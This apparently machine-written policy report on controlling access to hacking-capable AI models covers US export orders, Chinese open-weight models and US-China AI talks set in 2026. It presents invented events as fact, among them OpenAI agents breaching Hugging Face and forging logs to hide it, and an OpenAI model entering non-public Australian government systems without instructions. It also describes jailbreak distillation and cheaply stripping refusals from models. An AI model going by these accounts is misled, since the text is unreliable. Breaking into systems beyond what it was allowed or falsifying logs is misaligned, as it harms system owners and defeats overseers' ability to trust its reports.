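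By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted version, which has the same underlying model but is available only to security teams and life scientists who pass Anthropic's vetting. The government still has a good deal of influence over access. It takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, and Anthropic has promised it early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

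### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from all countries, and Commerce did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence use the models had enabled. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

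American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Using Fable may not count as a "release", because users get answers without seeing the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts one possible government reply, that access amounts to release because customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same logic, a model's answers should not count as a release of the model just because a customer might use them to distil it.

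A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Another order on the same basis would meet the same objections. Congress could settle the matter by giving Commerce explicit power over access to hosted models. Until it does, any international promise that relied on this power would have an uncertain legal basis.

### Should rivals get defensive access?

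While Mythos was open only to chosen partners, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic officials for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials). The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

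There is a reasonable case for helping. Chinese banks and hospitals face some of the same criminals as American ones and run some of the same software, and an intruder who breaks into a Chinese supplier may be able to reach its customers abroad. Refusing access also does not stop Chinese companies from developing similar abilities. Yang, Liu and Osawa reported in *The Information*, citing three people familiar with the chief executive's thinking, that the preview of Mythos prompted DeepSeek to take outside investment for the first time, raising $7.4 billion. But DeepSeek was responding to the model's existence, so sharing the model might not have changed that.

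The case against direct access seems stronger. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix will find the same flaws for a spy. Anthropic would have had no good way to check what a Chinese institution did with the results, or whether the state had forced it to hand them over. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

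Sharing repairs avoids much of this problem. Anthropic reported the flaws it had found in OpenBSD and Linux to their maintainers, and the repairs protect Chinese users as well as American ones. Anthropic's verification programme also allows managed services, in which an approved firm's staff run the model, review the results and give the customer only the finished work. In principle, such a firm could check a hospital's systems in a rival country without giving anyone there access to the model. But the hospital would have to open its systems to foreigners, and its government might object to that even more.

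### Chips rented abroad

The United States also restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading processor from the American chipmaker Nvidia could still rent time on one in another country. In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to close this gap. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

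The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence because of the risk of diversion, except for some American-owned customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a 90-day delay, but the law firm's account is later and more detailed.

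These controls affect who can train large models or run them at scale, and most criminals need to do neither. A thief who logs in to a hosted model with a stolen key uses the provider's own chips, in a lawful data centre, under a legitimate customer's name. An extortionist running a downloaded model may need only a few rented processors, presumably far less than "significant" computing power. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it does not cover a gang in London. It might eventually hold back the Chinese laboratories whose open-weight models attackers used in the autumn of 2026, but that would be a slow and indirect way of stopping the attackers.

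The June order had a similar weakness. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality that evening, a German engineer repairing a hospital's network would have lost access, while an American criminal, or a foreign one using a stolen American account, would have kept it.

### What lawful users pay

Identity checks give a contractor a person's passport details and an image of their face. A provider that keeps conversations for 30 days stores confidential questions from law firms and hospitals, which a thief might steal. Anthropic admitted that its retention rule had "real costs" with customers. These conditions seem fair for people who want a powerful hacking model with relaxed safeguards, but they would be much harder to justify for everyone who uses an ordinary model to write letters, especially when a criminal can avoid them by downloading a different model.

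Excluding users by nationality gives less protection and has more drawbacks. The June ban cut off foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House pointed out in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Because lawful US residents do not count as foreign nationals under the export rules, a provider would have to check immigration papers as well as passports.

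Organisations outside the United States also learned in June that a tool they relied on could disappear within hours because of a decision in Washington. Fortune (2026) described another shutdown as a continuing risk for Anthropic's business. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. That would give foreign hospitals and banks some warning, but no say in the decision. Some may prefer a weaker model that no government can switch off, and many such models are Chinese and open-weight.

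## What can be done about models anyone can download?

A sudden order from Washington cannot cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded, whether the user is a hospital or an extortionist. The best open-weight models of late 2026 come mostly from three Chinese companies: Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes GLM; and DeepSeek. Almost any step a government or developer might take against misuse of these models is easier before the weights are released than afterwards.

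### Why nobody can recall a release

Once a developer posts the file containing a model's weights, anyone can save a private copy, pass it through a file-sharing network or upload it elsewhere under a new name. A website can search for exact copies by their digital fingerprint, but changing a few weights changes the fingerprint and barely affects what the model can do. Users also shrink models, merge them and train them further, so a popular release soon has many modified versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of American businesses' use of these models is hard to track, because companies can build a renamed, modified version into a product without disclosing its origin.

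A model gets most of its knowledge from an enormous first stage of training and learns to refuse requests in a much smaller later one, so a user can cheaply remove the refusals through further training without losing the knowledge. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. This further training is not always necessary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's newest model refused none of the institute's hacking tests.

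A downloaded model usually has no provider to monitor its use, but the largest models are a partial exception. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, over forty times the memory of a top home graphics card. Most people who want to use it must rent servers or pay a company to run it, and either kind of company could check its customers. But models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI.

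### The gap in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available hosted model first reached the current best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. The first hosted model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

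The gap is longer for hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. AISI based its July estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that the model had to break into step by step.

| Published in 2026 | Measure | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
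|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch Capabilities Index (general) | Best models since January | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July | AISI hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October | Epoch's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| 3 December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (general) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| 8 December | AISI's new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |

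AISI's December test compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results put them in the same class. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

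These measurements have known biases. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The measured gap also depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in May, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. A model can also catch up in one skill before another. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8 for Mythos 5. It scored 54.4 per cent against Mythos 5's 78.0 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

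### What five months are worth

On 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first partners, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi, a roughly equal model that anyone could download. The large companies in Project Glasswing had been using the earlier Mythos Preview since April, so they had about seven months to find flaws before Kimi's release. Ordinary security teams could apply for vetted access only from 6 October, which left them 29 days at most, and a testing firm might spend two weeks of that waiting for a decision.

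A defender who waits for access has only the rest of the lag to find flaws, write repairs and get every user to install them. For those later applicants, the lag was about five months and the wait about four, leaving them about one month. A restriction therefore loses most of its value if vetting is slow. Shortening the wait is also much easier than lengthening the lag, because the provider controls the wait, while no single company or government controls the lag.

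A provider that restricts each new model in turn keeps defenders ahead as the frontier advances. But downloadable models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that governments should measure what Chinese models can do in absolute terms as well as how far they trail. If the lag holds, a downloadable model will solve AISI's hardest simulated network by about the middle of 2027, and the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's hosted frontier models that year.

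### Copying and theft

The White House blamed part of this catching up on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful, since the new model can learn the method as well as the result.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. He wrote that they used jailbreaks, and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected "the baseless allegations" and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property (Alper and Khanna, 2026). Their report, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*,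 includes no reply from a Chinese developer.

The House committees went further in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping supply the data used to train Chinese models. The first conclusion may be too strong, at least for hacking. Only vetted organisations could query Mythos 5 without restrictions, so Z.ai is unlikely to have got GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws mainly by copying Mythos 5.

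That is also a reason to restrict the strongest models. Fewer accounts mean fewer answers to copy, so vetting users may lengthen the lag as well as keep criminals out in the meantime. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added other obstacles to copying in October, such as preventing users from rewriting a conversation's history, which can draw out the model's reasoning.

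Someone who stole a closed frontier model's weights would not have to wait for downloadable models to catch up. If the thief kept the weights private, nobody else would gain access. If the thief published them, anyone could download the model, and nobody could undo the release.

### Measures before release

Testing has to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, on the assumption that users will remove them. Kimi K3 shows that outsiders can test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.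 In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

These results were fairly reassuring, but Moonshot would still have decided whether to publish if they had been alarming. Official testers are often later than this. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Remler wants the US government to publish such assessments within 72 hours of a release. That would warn defenders sooner but would not stop anyone from getting the model.

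Developers have also begun to delay releasing model weights. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. Moonshot left eleven days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights. Two weeks is enough time to find some software flaws, but few large organisations could install the fixes on all their systems in that time. The delays matter more as a precedent, because a company that agrees to wait two weeks has accepted that some models should not be released immediately.

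Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material a user might later try to extract. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted extensive retraining on such text and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method works less well for a model that can search the internet.

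Filtering is probably less suited to hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing it, as Maier describes, but AISI still found the model equal to Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. The reduction may have been shallow, or it may have worked as intended while most of the tests needed other skills, such as finding a forgotten password. Many of the real attacks that autumn relied on such openings.

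### Measures after release

Governments could require the websites that host models to remove dangerous ones, or to ask for test results before accepting an upload. Removing the original did not stop ARTEX from circulating. A large model is harder to pass around than a small program, but one host in a country without the rule would be enough to keep it available. Asking for test results seems more promising, because a developer who wants many users needs a well-known site.

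Governments can also intervene through the companies that rent out servers while the strongest open models are too big to run on a home computer. Remler proposes that the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that run models from developers it does not trust. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

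The remaining option is to accept that the models will spread and prepare for it. One difficulty is that AI can help attackers exploit flaws in open-source software after programmers repair them but before users receive the update. The repair is often public by then, and it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports using GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use AI to find more flaws will therefore also give attackers more clues, unless software makers deliver updates much faster.

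### Openness and its critics

Open models can be useful to defenders. In July, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff turned to closed American models for help, but the safeguards blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council about this in September and argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a greater risk than powerful AI. A vetted-access programme partly answers this complaint, but only for defenders who have joined before they are attacked.

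Some kinds of safety research, including AISI's own, require access to model weights. Price also matters, especially in poorer countries. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. Pakistan's government warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

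Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. He concludes that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. Once one developer has published them, restrictions elsewhere do not help much. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. If each had a 90 per cent chance of withholding a dangerous model, and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would withhold theirs would be about 48 per cent.

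After October's run of serious software flaws, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He described cyber risks from AI as starting to materialise, but guessed that software repair had sped up as well. The critics' argument is strongest for models that cross a new threshold of danger and much weaker for those whose abilities are already available in earlier downloads, since withholding these protects nobody and deprives honest users. Testing before release would show which kind a model is.

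### What China asks of its developers

China's government has encouraged open models while insisting on control. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as the House committees noted. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and to ensure "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

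A Chinese developer must submit documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before offering an AI product to the public. The assessment rules mostly concern political content, such as "socialist core values", so passing does not show that a model would refuse to help a foreign thief. The rules also suit a chatbot, which its operator can keep adjusting, better than model weights that have been downloaded abroad. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, lists safety risks ranging from supply chains to challenges to the social order, but it is non-binding guidance.

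Draft Chinese export rules of 16 October 2026 would apply more directly to open releases. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports, and companies would have to register before exporting them. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the rules would ban the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). It also said that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered and gained permission to release models openly. The rules would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November.

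The draft would apply at the right moment, before the weights leave China, but its main purpose seems to be protecting Chinese data and technology. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best models, also on national security grounds (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Still, Beijing could use registration to require tests for criminal misuse, either by its own choice or under an agreement with Washington.

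### Has Washington restricted Chinese open models?

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to Zhou. He describes limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American firms may sell to Z.ai, the developer of GLM, but does not stop anyone from downloading the model. The House committees' recommendations of 20 November begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

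The United States has put little pressure on its own open developers either. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases, and the voluntary federal review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models, according to Hess (2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies had argued in an open letter in July that "premature restrictions" would drive users to Chinese models, according to Chow (2026), *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. These companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound if only American developers face the restrictions. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open model, which was about six months behind the hosted frontier on Raschka's measure.

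A licensing law might also conflict with the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. American companies would mostly obey a ban on using Chinese models, but a gang abroad could keep using the copies it already has.

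## What have the United States and China agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had committed in writing only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The sentences that set these up do not mention criminals, terrorists or any other non-state actors, or the protocol that Bessent announced in May. The two governments could do much more by influencing how their companies release future models, although they cannot take back copies of models that criminals already have.

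### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement or joint project. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US pressure on their AI industry, including controls on chip exports.

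Biden and Xi Jinping went a little further in Lima that November, when, according to the White House, both affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement concerns the two states' own arsenals, so it does not address what anyone else does with AI.

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments' dealings over AI were mostly about chips. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Xi named AI as an area for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). The first Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) were about fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

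### The protocol announced in Beijing

The protocol originated in Bessent's CNBC interview of 14 May 2026. He was less definite than the headlines, speaking of a protocol "in terms of, how do we go forward" on good practice, so that non-state actors could not get the models. He stated an intention but left open whether the protocol would be a set of rules, a list of good practices or just an agenda for further talks.

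Lawder reports that Bessent also said the United States would build its own standards and values into the protocol, then "roll those out to the world". Bessent did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Chinese officials had little reason to endorse a protocol on those terms.

Trump was vaguer when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether there would be some agreement on guardrails. He replied, "That could be. We talked about it," and added that it was hard to put guardrails on a technology while the two countries were competing over it.

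The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, announced consensus on several issues and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, in answer to a reporter's question about AI, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had held constructive discussions and had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Geopolitechs' account of his answer does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The same article noted that the White House had not formally announced even the dialogue.

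According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), Bessent told CNBC in September, after his next round of talks with China, that he hoped to start discussing protocols that would give the two sides a common understanding of the main AI risks, including non-state actors. His remark is the best evidence on whether a protocol text existed, and it suggests that the two governments had not settled one in May. A confidential draft may exist, but the protocol is best treated as an American proposal that Bessent announced before the negotiations had begun.

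### From May to September

The dialogue took four months to arrange. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed its importance in preparatory meetings and wanted it to be a major result of Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans sounded less eager. A Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October". Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, had been gauging Chinese counterparts' reactions to the American proposals.

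Relations over AI meanwhile got worse. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and that China called the accusation groundless. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

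The danger officials had in mind also changed. In May they were worried about criminals or terrorists getting hold of Mythos. By September OpenAI had disclosed that nearly 700 of its own agents had taken part in the Hugging Face breach and had forged logs to hide what they had done. No outsider had obtained the model, so no restriction on access would have helped. This probably explains part of the shift from planning to keep models away from people to planning to exchange warnings.

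### The first AI Dialogue

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. They discussed AI, tariffs and a new Board of Trade. China's commerce ministry later called the AI part the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva two years earlier.

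Attaching AI to the trade talks gave the subject to officials who meet often and report to the two presidents, and took it away from the diplomats and security officials who had led in Geneva. China could have chosen Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates its policy on technology and AI and whom Chen's sources had mentioned as an alternative to He. Any arrangement to keep AI from criminals would eventually need police, cyber agencies and people who test models, who don't normally work for a trade negotiator. A dispute over tariffs could now also interrupt the AI talks.

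According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the negotiators left out chip export controls. These controls are one of China's main complaints, so leaving them out presumably made the other topics easier to discuss.

Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, but Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the notification mechanism.

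Bessent told the news site Axios that the New York talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) also quotes his view of why Beijing had become interested: "they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He cited an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

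If Bessent is right, China has its own reasons to worry about what its companies release, though this is an American official's reading of Chinese thinking. Beijing also has other fears about AI. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government. The two governments could therefore agree to fight the misuse of AI while meaning different things by "misuse". Both would apply the term to a ransomware gang's use of AI, but perhaps only Beijing would apply it to a foreign group using a chatbot to write criticism of the Communist Party.

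### The September statements compared

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list of results the next day, available in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the AI passages from the two documents side by side. They are nearly identical, and each is three sentences long.

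| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
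| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Non-state actors | Not in the AI passage | Not in any of the eight items |

The different names probably matter little. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the English text of the Chinese statement uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two texts should cover the same events. Outside government, the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, so readers could take an "SI incident" to be rarer than an "AI incident".

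Agreeing to "exchange views" does not commit either country to restrict a model, test one or investigate anybody. The promise to establish a channel is firmer, because an observer could later check whether the channel exists, but neither passage gives a date for it.

Xi came closest to the subject of keeping AI from criminals and other non-state actors when he met Trump on 24 September. He proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That phrase would cover criminals, but it does not appear in either written passage on AI.

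The Chinese list does mention criminals in its item on drugs. American and Chinese police had jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and their chemical ingredients, and caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. So the two governments were willing to include cooperation against criminals in a summit statement when they had some to report.

The Chinese list ends with a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, though news coverage such as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described both together.

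American officials quickly stressed that they had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). During the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

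### Who staffs the incident channel, and what sets off an alert?

The governments have not said publicly which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) noted both gaps the day after the announcement, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that both remained, and that nothing public set out what either side should do after an alert.

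Bessent's remarks suggest that the details of the channel were still undecided. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced it, Axios published an interview in which he said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The interview may have been recorded before the summit. If it was recorded afterwards, the two leaders had agreed to create a channel but had left its rules for later.

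He comes closest to naming a trigger in his later description, where he says either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That fits a laboratory accident fairly well. The developer sees what its model has done and tells its government, which notifies the other government before anyone there mistakes the accident for an attack.

The channel is much less suited to incidents involving criminals. If a gang uses an altered copy of Kimi to attack an American hospital, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government has any record of it. The Americans would notice first, and they would be telling China about an incident involving a Chinese model. Nobody has explained whether the channel is meant for such reports.

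Real cases don't make the threshold any easier to guess. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The model was American and the victim was an ally, so the United States might see no reason to tell China. But China might want to know that an American model had broken into a government system without instructions, since the next system could be Chinese. The leak through Kimi that Bessent described involved Chinese data, a Chinese model and an American company, and either government could argue that the other should have called.

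According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that unless the two sides agree on when to give notice and how to respond, one could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. A call might also go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, thought the two sides could easily set up a notification mechanism but doubted they would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also note that the private sector is absent, which seems a serious omission because the companies would usually be the first to know of a problem.

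Even a well-run channel would not help keep a model from criminals, since it only carries news of what has already happened. It would be useful against non-state actors in the case Chan raised, where a group makes an attack on one country look like the work of the other. A quick and credible denial could then prevent a much larger conflict.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two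 systems". The article's account of the speech does not mention non-state actors, the reason he had given for talking to China in May.

凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the website of the broadcaster Phoenix TV, described the channel as something the Americans hoped to build with China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for wider cooperation in trade, technology and other fields. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human control among the subjects of the Dialogue, so China had not publicly confirmed Bessent's agenda.

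Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, three days after Washington announced tighter restrictions on advanced chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Because neither leader has defined the guardrails, they cannot bind developers, and nobody could show that either country had broken them.

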